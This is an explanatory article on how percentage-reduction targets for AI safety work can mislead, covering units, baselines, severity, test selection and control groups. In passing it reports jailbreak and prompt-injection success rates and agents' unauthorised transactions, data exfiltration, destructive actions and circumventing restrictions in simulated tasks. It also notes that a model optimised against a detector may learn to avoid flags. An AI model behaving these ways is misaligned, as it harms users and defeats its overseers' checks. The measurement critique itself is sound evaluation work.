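# Percentage-reduction targets for AI safety interventions and how they can mislead

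## What a percentage-reduction target is and why developers use one

A percentage-reduction target counts a change to an AI system as successful if a measured rate falls by at least X% from its baseline. The rate is usually the share of the system's outputs that a checking procedure marks as bad. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe their safety work in terms of percentage reductions.

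Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm when users talk about hurting themselves. Before retraining the model on better answers, its engineers agree to call the work a success if flagged responses fall by 70%. This target is easy to understand, but checking it requires knowing what the team changed, which responses count as bad, who or what flags them, which conversations are included, and what the 70% is measured against.

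### The parts of the target

The retraining is the *behavioural safety intervention*, a change meant to make an AI system produce a harmful kind of output less often. Developers can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), put a filter between the model and the user, or route certain conversations to a different model. Developers often start this work in response to flags. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the company's safeguards staff take problems its detection systems have flagged to the teams that train the model. Those teams may then update the reward model, which scores answers during training, or adjust the system prompt.

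The *behaviour* is the kind of output the team wants to reduce. "Encourages self-harm" is too vague for two people to apply the same way, so someone has to define it more precisely. For its work on users in distress, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that it calls taxonomies. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), these set out the properties of sensitive conversations and describe what good and bad responses look like.

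A *detector*, which reads only text, then applies the definition. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), a second language model acting as judge, or a human rater. The responses it marks are "flagged", and the share of responses flagged is a *proxy metric*, a quantity that the team measures in place of the target harm. The *target harm* is the injury or loss that the intervention is meant to prevent. In this example, it is a person hurting themselves after a conversation with the chatbot.

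The team also needs conversations to run the detector on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the developer's report on the model's safety tests at release, distinguishes two sources. An offline evaluation uses a fixed *test set* of messages that the developer writes or selects in advance, while an online measurement samples real traffic. The team then compares the new measurement with a *baseline*, which can be a system, a period or a test result. The simplest baseline is the old model's result on the same test set.

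The remaining part of the target is the 70%, the *cut-off* between success and failure. Many classifiers also have a threshold, the score above which they flag a response. Changing that threshold changes the flagged rate even if the chatbot stays the same, so a description of the detector should include it.

### The arithmetic

The calculation itself is short:

reduction = 1 − (new rate / old rate)

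Suppose the team tests both models on 10,000 prompts. The detector flags 400 of the old model's responses, a rate of 4%, and 120 of the new model's, a rate of 1.2%. The *relative reduction*, the fall as a share of the starting rate, is 1 − (1.2 / 4) = 0.70, or 70%, which exactly meets the team's target. The *absolute reduction* is 2.8 percentage points, or 280 fewer flagged responses.

Once the team knows the old rate, a reduction target sets a ceiling on the new one. With a baseline of 4%, "at least 70% lower" means "at most 1.2%". A developer can also set a ceiling directly, without a baseline. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends something like this to companies that build products on its models. It gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion. In its example of a good one, a content filter should flag fewer than 0.1% of outputs for toxicity in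 10,000 trials, which means at most nine flagged outputs.

A ceiling sets the highest acceptable rate, regardless of how far the rate must fall to reach it. To meet the ceiling in Anthropic's example, a chatbot that starts at 4% would need a reduction of more than 97.5%, while one that starts at 0.05% would already pass. A team that cares about both the final rate and the size of the reduction has to write down a target for each.

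### Results reported afterwards and targets set beforehand

Percentages of this form are common in developers' publications and research papers. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning version gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than its predecessor, o3. Two months later, OpenAI reported a 65% to 80% fall in responses that did not fully meet its standards for mental-health conversations. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that makes a model backtrack and criticise its own draft when a monitor raises an alarm. The share of responses that a separate classifier flagged as harmful fell from 12.28% to 4.53%, a 63% reduction by the formula.

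All three are results reported after the work was finished, as most published percentages are. A result shows how far a rate moved, but not whether the developer would have considered a 40% reduction a failure, or how many other measurements it could have reported instead. Suppose the chatbot team runs three detectors over the same responses and finds reductions of 74%, 52% and 31%. An announcement that says "74%" is true. But if the team had committed in advance to the detector that shows 52%, the same retraining would have missed the target. So it's a mistake to read a published percentage as a target met, unless the developer also shows that it set the target before it had the results.

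Some criteria are set before the results are known. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, publishes its grade boundaries together with its method. It divides the percentage of a system's responses that its detector classes as violating by the same percentage for a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns the grade "Very Good", which amounts to a target of at least 50% fewer violations than the reference. If the reference score is 3%, for example, a system needs 1.5% or less. The reference score comes from other developers' products and is the worse of the two scores achieved by the best small, relatively open models. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed ceiling of 0.1% instead.

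The EU's AI Act contains a looser version of this idea. It requires high-risk systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The metrics and thresholds must be set before the test, but the article doesn't specify any percentages or require a reduction.

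### Why developers want a number

The most obvious reason to use a percentage-reduction target is that it commits a team in advance to a definition of success. A team that has spent three months on a fix wants it to have worked, and can usually find a way to read mixed results as success. Agreeing on a number beforehand makes this harder. It also gives a manager or customer something specific to hold the team to, which a goal like "safer responses" does not. Wanting this discipline is reasonable, though people disagree about whether a fixed threshold is the best way to get it.

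Developers also use numbers to compare versions. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compares each new model with its predecessor to follow "the progression of safety". Relative figures suit this purpose because developers deliberately make their tests hard, so the absolute levels often mean little. The card describes an older test of disallowed content, which no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones because recent models score almost perfectly, and a harder test that OpenAI built alongside it. A failure rate of 8% on a test full of difficult cases is not an estimate of how often ordinary users see failures, as OpenAI warns about its mental-health evaluations. But if one version fails 8% of the hard cases and the next fails 2%, a developer can at least argue that the change went in the right direction.

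*AILuminate* makes a related argument for ratios. Its detector tends to label too many responses unsafe, which inflates every system's measured rate of unsafe responses. Because the reference system's rate is inflated too, the ratio between the two is distorted less than either rate alone. The bias cancels out completely only if the detector multiplies both rates by the same factor, for example by doubling them. If it adds the same number of false alarms to both, the ratio still changes.

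The harm itself is also hard to observe. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a researcher reading messages at random would have to read a million to find a hundred. The events that matter most are rarer still, and they happen offline, to people whose later lives the developer can't follow and mostly has no right to. *AILuminate* describes testing with prompts recorded from real, unknowing users as almost impossible, partly for privacy reasons, and MLCommons paid contractors to write prompts instead. Flagged responses to invented prompts are very different from injuries, but a team can count them this week and recount them after the next change.

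Finally, someone has to decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. The grades in *AILuminate* exist for people who make these decisions without technical training. A pass mark gives them a yes-or-no answer that a spreadsheet of error rates doesn't, though that answer may be wrong.

A percentage-reduction target can be useful without being sufficient on its own. Anthropic advises developers that most uses need several criteria, and an experiment by Hu and colleagues illustrates why. They tested contrastive decoding, which steers a model away from the words that a deliberately unsafe model would prefer. At full strength, it cut the flagged rate from 12.28% to 6.55%, a reduction of 47%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no correction dropped from 64.5 to nearly zero. A team with a 40% target and no other criterion would have declared success with a chatbot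 that nobody could use. When the researchers applied the technique only after a monitor had raised an alarm, the flagged rate fell further, to 4.57%, and the responses kept much of their quality.

### Goodhart's law

A second criterion protects against damage that the first one doesn't measure, but it does less about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart coined the law in a joking footnote to a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, after a statistical relationship the Bank of England had relied on broke down.

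In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes helping to estimate how the amount of money in Britain moved with incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank of England used this to argue for lifting its direct controls on lending, since it could steer the money supply through interest rates instead. Once the controls were gone, banks competed hard for deposits. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in other countries, where the indicator that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked.

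Goodhart's law is most often quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, trace that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The wording is too strong, since a measure can stay useful for a good while after it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say the problem starts later, when people have optimized a metric so heavily that further optimization does nothing or makes things worse. To guard against this, MLCommons keeps the make-up of the detector in *AILuminate* secret, because a developer who had a copy could use it as a filter and get a perfect score with a system that was not perfectly safe.

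### From a met target to less harm

Suppose the chatbot team reports its 70%. To conclude that fewer people will hurt themselves, we need several separate claims to hold. The *count* has to measure something that matters, in a unit that does not hide how many cases remain. The *baseline* has to fairly represent what users would otherwise have had. The *detector* has to catch bad responses about as well after the retraining as before it, and the *cut-off* has to separate results that differ in a way that matters. *Optimisation* must not have distorted the result. If the team trained the model against the detector, or picked the version that scored best on it, the model may have become better at avoiding flags than at helping people. The improvement also has to carry over from the test set to *use*, with real people in long, untidy conversations. Finally, the responses that disappeared have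 to be ones that would have contributed to *harm*.

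## What the percentage counts

The chatbot team got its 70% reduction by counting flagged responses, which fell from 400 to 120 per 10,000 after the retraining. Someone else could use the same two models, prompts and detector, count something different, and correctly calculate a 20% reduction or even an increase.

### Rates and numbers of cases

A 70% reduction can be large or tiny in absolute terms, depending on the starting rate. If a chatbot gives bad responses 10% of the time, the reduction brings the rate down to 3%, which means 700 fewer bad responses in every 10,000. If the starting rate is 0.01%, it falls to 0.003%, which means an average of 0.7 fewer in every 10,000.

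A smaller absolute reduction in the rate may still prevent more bad responses if the product has far more users. At a billion responses a month, a fall from 0.01% to 0.003% means 70,000 fewer bad responses. At 10,000 responses a month, a fall from 10% to 3% means 700 fewer. To compare the two, a reader needs each product's old rate, new rate and number of responses.

Use also changes over time, and OpenAI mentions its growing user base when it explains why some ChatGPT conversations involve mental distress. The number of cases left, as a share of the old number, is:

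cases remaining = (1 − reduction in rate) × growth in use

If the rate of bad responses falls by 70% while use triples, 90% of the cases remain (0.3 × 3 = 0.9). If use grows to more than about 3.3 times its earlier level, there are more bad responses than before the retraining. It would be unfair to blame the retraining, since without it the cases would have risen in proportion to use. The rate is the better measure of whether the retraining worked, but a developer who has only shown a lower rate can't claim that fewer people are running into the problem.

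Published summaries often give only the ratio. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Half as many could mean thousands fewer or a handful fewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or 0.135% and 0.063%. That is a relative reduction of 53% and an absolute reduction of 39 flags.

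### Claims, responses and conversations

Even when a report gives both rates, the percentage depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. According to OpenAI, this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response, which gives each response more chances to contain a mistake.

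Suppose the old model makes 8 claims per response and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a response contains at least one error is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57.0%. Now suppose the new model gets each claim wrong 7.7% of the time, a 23% reduction, but makes 10 claims per response. Its chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.923^10, or 55.1%, only 3% lower than the old model's. If it had kept to 8 claims, that chance would have been 17% lower.

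The example treats OpenAI's 23% as a fall in the error rate. Taken literally, "more likely to be factually correct" would mean the share of correct claims rose by 23%. That's possible only if at most 81% of claims were correct before, which could be true of conversations chosen because a model had made mistakes in them.

The better unit depends on how people use the answers. Someone looking up a single date cares about the error rate per claim, while someone pasting a whole answer into a report cares whether it contains any error. Longer answers also have value of their own, since the new model in the invented example gives 9.2 correct claims per response, up from 7.2 for the old one.

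For GPT-5, the difference between the units ran the other way. OpenAI reported that the faster version of the model, gpt-5-main, had a 26% lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o and gave 44% fewer responses with a major error. OpenAI's chart of these results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, and the share of responses with a major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%. The reductions differ partly because the claim rate includes minor errors. But gpt-5-main also wrote less, with 5.9 correct claims per response against 6.8 for GPT-4o. From these figures we can estimate that wrong claims per response fell from about 1.0 to 0.6, or 38%, which is between the two reductions OpenAI reported.

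A developer could also improve either rate without making the model more reliable. Shorter answers lower the share of responses with an error, and padding answers with obvious truths lowers the share of claims that are wrong. Reporting both rates makes this easier to notice. OpenAI measures errors both ways in its August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, but the card's summary of "roughly 60%" lower error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't specify whether they are per claim or per response.

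For the chatbot team, the conversation may be a more natural unit than the response. OpenAI tests how its models handle mental health in extended conversations with simulated users, and it reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If each message independently had a 2% chance of breaking the policy, about 33% of conversations with 20 model messages would contain at least one violation (1 − 0.98^20). A distressed person experiences the whole conversation, so the 2% figure understates how often such people get a bad response.

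### Repeated tries

The same calculation applies to a person who keeps coming back. If each response fails with probability p, independently of the others, a user who tries k times meets at least one failure with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an intervention lowers p from 1% to 0.3%. The reduction in this probability then depends on how often the user tries:

| Tries by one user | Chance of a failure, old model | Chance of a failure, new model | Reduction |
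|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 70% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.0% | 69% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.0% | 59% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 77.7% | 22% |

People who get twenty responses a day from a chatbot reach 500 responses in under a month. For them, the retraining mostly delays the first failure, from the 100th response on average to the 333rd.

Whether this matters depends on how the failures cause harm. The expected number of failures in 500 tries still falls by 70%, from 5 to 1.5. If each failure does a little damage separately, as an insulting reply might, 70% is the right figure. But a person trying to get instructions for a weapon needs only one success, so the drop in the chance of at least one failure, from 99.3% to 77.7%, is a better measure. Both measures could apply to self-harm, because one terrible reply at the wrong moment could be enough to cause it, and so could weeks of mildly bad ones.

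Security researchers have run into this problem with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful on a harmful request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival method got one response per request. A request that gets a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. The two percentages therefore measured different things, and comparing them couldn't show which method was better.

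The formula also assumes that p is the same for every prompt, but p can vary. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The average success rate of a single try stayed at around 20% for most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Many requests became less likely to work, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, and 49 tries often included at least one of those successes.

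A safety intervention could lower the average rate of harmful answers and still let more people get one by repeating a prompt. Suppose that before the change, 10% of harmful prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. Afterwards, every harmful prompt gets one 3% of the time. The average has fallen by 70%, from 10% to 3%. But among people who try their prompt 49 times, the share who succeed rises from 10% to 78%. This is an extreme case, but knowing the average rate isn't enough to rule it out.

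A developer can avoid some of the confusion by stating the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, measured how often instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack a model. For the GPT-6 Astra card, it estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This is a 69% reduction for an attacker with 15 attempts, but the reduction may be different for an attacker with 500.

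### Severity

Counting flags treats every flagged output as equally bad. Suppose a detector flags 100 outputs, of which 90 are mild and 10 are severe, and we judge a severe output to be 50 times as harmful as a mild one. The weighted total is 90 × 1 + 10 × 50 = 590. An intervention that removes 75 mild outputs cuts flags by 75% but weighted harm by only 75 / 590, or about 13%. Another intervention that removes 8 severe outputs and no mild ones cuts flags by 8% and weighted harm by 68%. A team with a target of 70% fewer flags would ship the first intervention, even though it removes none of the severe outputs.

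The weight of 50 is arbitrary. There is no way to measure how many mildly dismissive replies are as bad as one that encourages suicide, and reasonable people would choose very different weights. With a weight of 5, removing the 75 mild outputs cuts the weighted harm by 54%, and with a weight of 500 it cuts it by 1.5%. A team that chooses the weight after seeing the results can choose one that produces a favorable percentage.

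I̶t̶ is usually better to report each severity level separately.

In the example, mild outputs fell by 83% and severe ones by 0%, so the problem is clear without any weighting. The separate figures also limit how much the choice of weights can matter, because the weighted reduction is an average of the reductions at each level and must lie between the smallest and the largest. If outputs at every level fall by at least 70%, weighted harm falls by at least 70% whatever the weights.

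Reporting severity levels separately still requires judgement. Someone has to draw the line between mild and severe, and to decide whether a rise in severe outputs is acceptable when mild ones fall. But readers can see that trade-off and disagree with it, which they can't do when they see only a single weighted number.

The Codex simulation shows that severe cases can have little effect on a pooled count. OpenAI sorted flags into levels from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while many lower-level flags concern things like overstated confidence. Flags at level 3 or above fell by 53%, and flags at levels 1 and 2 fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. The total across all levels also fell by 30%, because the milder flags outnumbered the serious ones by more than a hundred to one. If the serious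 flags had doubled, the total would still have fallen by 29%.

A pooled count can also make a model look worse when its serious failures haven't changed. In a similar simulation, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was low-severity, and the level-3 rate was 0.01% for both models.

### Categories added together

Adding up different kinds of harm causes a similar problem. Suppose 380 of the chatbot team's original 400 flagged responses were to users venting about a bad day and 20 were to users who had mentioned a method of suicide. After the retraining, 80 flagged responses are to the first group and 40 are to the second. The total is 120, so the team has met its 70% target, but flagged responses to the users in most danger have doubled.

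OpenAI's tests of a *confirmation policy* provide a real example. The policy is a set of instructions that tells an AI agent when to stop and ask for approval, for instance before making a purchase. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through simulated office tasks with and without it:

| Unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | −81% |
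| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | −38% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | −35% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | −77% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | −100% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | +25% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | −50% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | −57% |

The policy clearly helped, but a company worried about leaked data would get a 38% reduction in leaks, compared with 57% for failures overall. The rise in service disruption is only 0.2 percentage points and may be due to chance. The category rates must have different denominators from the overall rate, since 38.0% of all tasks can't end in an unauthorised transaction if only 18.8% of them go wrong. The overall figure therefore depends partly on how many tasks of each kind OpenAI put in the test.

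A percentage-reduction target can't cover a category that starts with no failures, because a relative change from zero is undefined. On a set of difficult prompts, OpenAI found no failures on extremism for GPT-5.1 and a failure rate of 7.5% for GPT-5.5. For this category, the team would need a ceiling on the failure rate instead. The simple average of the failure rates across all nine categories still fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

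### How the percentage is worded

The same change also looks very different depending on whether a developer counts successes or failures. In one of OpenAI's tests of hidden malicious instructions, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The success rate rose by 3.7%, while the failure rate fell by 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

A reader who has both rates can convert one figure into the other, but OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) doesn't give them. The post describes training and short safety notes that help ChatGPT take account of earlier warning signs, including those from previous conversations. Tests spanning several conversations measured how often GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default ChatGPT model, gave the intended safe response. OpenAI says that this performance "improved by 52%" when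 the risk was harm to other people and by 39% when it was suicide or self-harm.

The 52% could mean at least three things. Suppose the model originally gave the safe response in 40% of the harm-to-others tests:

| Meaning of "improved by 52%" | New safe rate | Reduction in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| The safe rate rose by 52% of itself | 60.8% | 35% |
| The safe rate rose by 52 percentage points | 92% | 87% |
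| Unsafe responses fell by 52% | 71.2% | 52% |

The most natural reading is that the safe rate rose by 52% of itself. Even then, we can't work out how far unsafe responses fell without the old safe rate. If s is the old safe rate and g is its relative improvement, then:

reduction in unsafe responses = g × s / (1 − s)

With g at 52%, an old safe rate of 20% gives a reduction of 13%, and an old safe rate of 60% gives a reduction of 78%. So we can't recover the base of OpenAI's percentage from the post. We can only find an upper limit. A rate can't exceed 100%, so on this reading the old safe rate was at most 66% in the harm-to-others tests and at most 72% in the suicide and self-harm tests.

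The wording matters just as much for a threshold set in advance. Before testing GPT-5.5's knowledge of biochemistry, which it uses to help judge the risk of biological weapons, OpenAI decided that "a jump in score of 30%" between models would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, so the next model would reach the threshold at about 61% if the 30% meant percentage points, or at about 40% if it meant 30% of the old score. OpenAI evidently meant percentage points, since it describes GPT-5.5's score of 32.32% as a difference of 1.35%. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power, scored 39.26%, which is 8.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's score but a relative increase of 27%, close to the 30% threshold.

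## Choosing the baseline

A team also has to choose where the old rate comes from. OpenAI used more than one baseline in its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations. It had retrained ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. The headline reduction was 65% to 80%, but OpenAI gave nine comparisons in the same post, covering three kinds of conversation and three ways of measuring.

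### One update, nine reductions

For the automated tests, OpenAI published the share of responses that complied with its guidelines, so the reductions in the last column are calculated from those shares.

| Kind of conversation | Real traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% (compliance rose from 27% to 92%) |
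| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 77% to 91%) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 97%) |

If OpenAI had set a target of 70%, three of the nine results would have met it: the automated tests for psychosis and for emotional reliance, and the traffic estimate for emotional reliance. None of the self-harm results would have met it, nor would any of the clinicians' ratings.

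The choice of old model can't explain the gap between 65% and 89% for psychosis, because the traffic estimates and the automated tests both use the version of GPT-5 from 15 August. The gap must come from the prompts or from how OpenAI scored the responses. OpenAI picked the test prompts because they were likely to draw bad responses, whereas real traffic contains whatever users write. For self-harm, the traffic estimate of 65% is slightly higher than the test result, but OpenAI attributes it to additional safeguards as well as to the improved model.

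The clinicians' ratings differ from the other results in three ways. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, rated a different set of responses, and used their own judgement, on which they often disagreed. They may have seen less improvement than the automated graders did. Or August's GPT-5 may have handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o, which would make the reduction larger when measured against it. For example, if the new model responded badly in an invented 6% of hard conversations, GPT-4o in 10% and August's GPT-5 in 17%, the reduction would be 40% against GPT-4o and 65% against August's GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would help to decide between these explanations, such as clinicians' ratings of the August model.

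Either GPT-4o or the August version of GPT-5 can be a reasonable baseline. Comparing with the August version shows what the October update changed, while comparing with GPT-4o shows whether people who used ChatGPT before GPT-5 now have something better. But readers need to know which model a percentage refers to, and OpenAI identifies the August version only in a footnote.

### Tests built from the old model's failures

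The two largest reductions in the table come from tests that OpenAI wrote for this update. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. This is a natural way to find hard prompts, but it puts the old model at a disadvantage.

Suppose two models each fail on 500 of 10,000 prompts, or 5%, and their failures are unrelated. They will both fail on about 25 of the same prompts. If a developer builds a test from the old model's 500 failures, the new model will fail on only about 25 of them and appear to have reduced failures by 95%, although the two models are equally safe overall. A test built from the new model's failures would make the old model look better by the same amount.

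More generally, let F be the number of prompts on which the old model fails. The new model still fails on k of these, and it also fails on n prompts that the old model handled well. Then:

reduction on a test of old failures = 1 − k / F

reduction on all prompts = 1 − (k + n) / F

The test leaves out n, the new failures. If retraining fixes 350 of the 500 old failures but causes 100 new ones, the test shows a 70% reduction, but the true reduction is 50%. The two figures agree only if the new model never fails where the old one succeeded. A retrained model probably shares more failures with the old model than an unrelated model would, so the distortion should usually be smaller than in the first example.

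The addendum also contains results on older tests, which OpenAI can't have built from the August model's failures because it already had them when that model launched. On the new tests, failures fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. On the two older self-harm tests, they fell by 47% and 44%. Selection may explain part of this difference, and so may OpenAI's decision to aim the update at mental health and emotional reliance, where it had more room to improve. The results don't show how much each contributed. They also include one small increase in failures, from 6.7% to 7.5% on extremism, which may be chance, but a test made only of old failures would miss an increase like this.

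Experiments outside AI safety provide evidence for the selection effect. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four sets of questions about language and common sense and removed those that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. A model tested on questions filtered with the same underlying model nearly always fell in the rankings and never rose.

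The filtering also made the questions harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the full sets, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models had filtered it. So a test built from one model's failures includes both cases that are difficult in general and cases that are difficult for that model in particular. Phang and colleagues advise against using the model that helped build such a test to measure how hard it is. A developer who uses that model as the baseline does something very similar.

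Bowman and Dahl warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that filtering a test to keep only the items a model fails can remove whole skills the model already has. If the chatbot team's old model responded well to teenagers, a test of its failures would contain few teenagers, and the team wouldn't notice if retraining had made those responses worse.

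One remedy is to build the test from failures found in both models. In the example with two equally safe models, the combined test has 975 prompts and each model fails on 500 of them, so the measured reduction is zero, as it should be. This works only if the team searches equally hard for both models' failures. The team also can't finish the test until the new model exists, though it can commit to the search procedure in advance.

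Despite these problems, hard prompts are useful because they produce enough failures to measure a change. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations will average about one failure before a 70% reduction and 0.3 after it, too few to measure the change. With the same reduction, a test of 1,000 hard prompts with a 50% failure rate will go from 500 failures to 150. OpenAI defends its tests on these grounds.

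OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, and the same caution should apply to the percentage reductions. For psychosis and similar conditions, about 11% of the failures remained on the automated test, but OpenAI estimates that 35% remained in real traffic. Choosing difficult prompts probably exaggerated the improvement on the test, but it's unlikely to have created all of it, because the traffic estimate doesn't depend on those prompts and also shows a large improvement.

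### Old failures that nobody reran

Another problem is that a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and how randomly the models picked their words. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got at least two different classifications. Some of this variation came from the judge, which was not perfectly consistent either.

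Suppose that out of the chatbot team's 10,000 prompts, 100 fail every time, 1,000 fail one time in five, and the rest never fail. The team runs the old model once and collects about 300 failures, 100 from the prompts that always fail and about 200 from those that sometimes do. If it runs the same model again on those 300 prompts, the first 100 fail again, but only about 40 of the other 200 do. Failures drop from about 300 to about 140, a 53% reduction with no change to the model.

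This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme the next time. A team that uses the original 300 failures as its baseline would meet a 70% target if the retrained model failed on 90 of the prompts. But the old model would have failed on only 140 of them on a second try, and 90 is only 36% lower than that.

The solution is simply to rerun the old model on the selected prompts and use the new result as the baseline. OpenAI seems to have done this, since the August model complied on 27% and 51% of its new tests, while a baseline of stored failures would have had no compliant responses. But rerunning doesn't fix the selection problem, because the remaining 140 failures are still in places where the old model happens to be weak, and another equally safe model might fail elsewhere.

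The expected regression depends on the prompts. Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable by the study's definition. That is a small sample, and the prompts were explicit requests for harmful content. People in distress often hint at what they mean, so the results may not apply to them.

### An unusually bad predecessor

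Even on a fair test, the previous model may be a poor guide to what users would otherwise have had. Suppose a developer's last four releases gave harmful responses at rates of 2%, 2%, 6% and 1.8%, in that order. The newest release's rate is 70% lower than the third's but only 10% lower than that of the first two. The 70% figure is accurate, but most of that reduction reverses the increase in the third release.

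If the target is a 70% reduction from the previous release, a developer whose failure rate alternated between 2% and 6.7% would meet it every second time without making lasting progress. To prevent this, the target could use the best earlier release or an average of several as the baseline.

A team can easily choose a misleading baseline, because it often starts work on a problem after a jump in the rate of flagged responses, and some jumps are partly chance. If the team uses the worst month as its baseline, the next month will usually look better whatever the team does, because of regression to the mean. The team could instead use the average of the previous six months, as long as it flagged responses the same way throughout.

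### Before and after, or side by side

Comparing one month with another can also mislead because users change as well as models. Suppose the chatbot team measures a flagged rate of 4% in May, releases the new model at the start of June, and measures 1.2% that month. This is a 70% reduction. But suppose the team also kept a random group of users on the old model in June, and the rate for that group was 2.4%, perhaps because exams had ended and fewer students were in distress. Compared with that group, the new model reduced the rate by 50%, and the fall from 4% to 2.4% would have happened without it.

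The users who stay on the old model are a *concurrent control group*: people who get the old treatment during the same period, so that outside changes affect both groups. The comparison is:

reduction = 1 − (new model's rate in June / old model's rate in June)

A control group can also show that an intervention worked better than a before-and-after comparison suggests. If the old model's rate had risen from 4% to 6% in June and the new model's rate was 1.8%, a before-and-after comparison would show a 55% reduction and the team would have missed its target. Comparing the two models' rates in June would show a 70% reduction.

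Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients would have changed without treatment. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* illustrates this with a simulated trial of two groups of 30 patients. In the simulation, patients' second measurements are on average 0.5 higher than their first, and the two treatments have the same effect. A researcher who compared either group only with its own starting values could easily credit the treatment with the rise.

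Trial reports often subtract the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* points out that random assignment makes the groups equal on average at the start, so subtracting the changes gives the same average effect as comparing the groups' final values. If the chatbot team assigned users to the two models at random, it therefore doesn't strictly need the May figure.

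OpenAI doesn't explain whether its traffic estimates compare two periods or two models running side by side. If they compare two periods, they could also reflect other changes described in the post, including wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and the rerouting of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A before-and-after figure can still fairly describe how ChatGPT as a whole improved, but it would be weaker evidence of the retraining's effect.

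A serious objection to using a control group is that some suicidal users would get a model the company believes is worse. Keeping people on the old model for months to get a more reliable percentage is hard to justify. But companies often release new models gradually, which creates a control group for a few days if they choose the first users at random. Companies can also send the same messages to both models and show users only one response. This works for single responses but not for whole conversations, because what a user writes next depends on the reply they saw.

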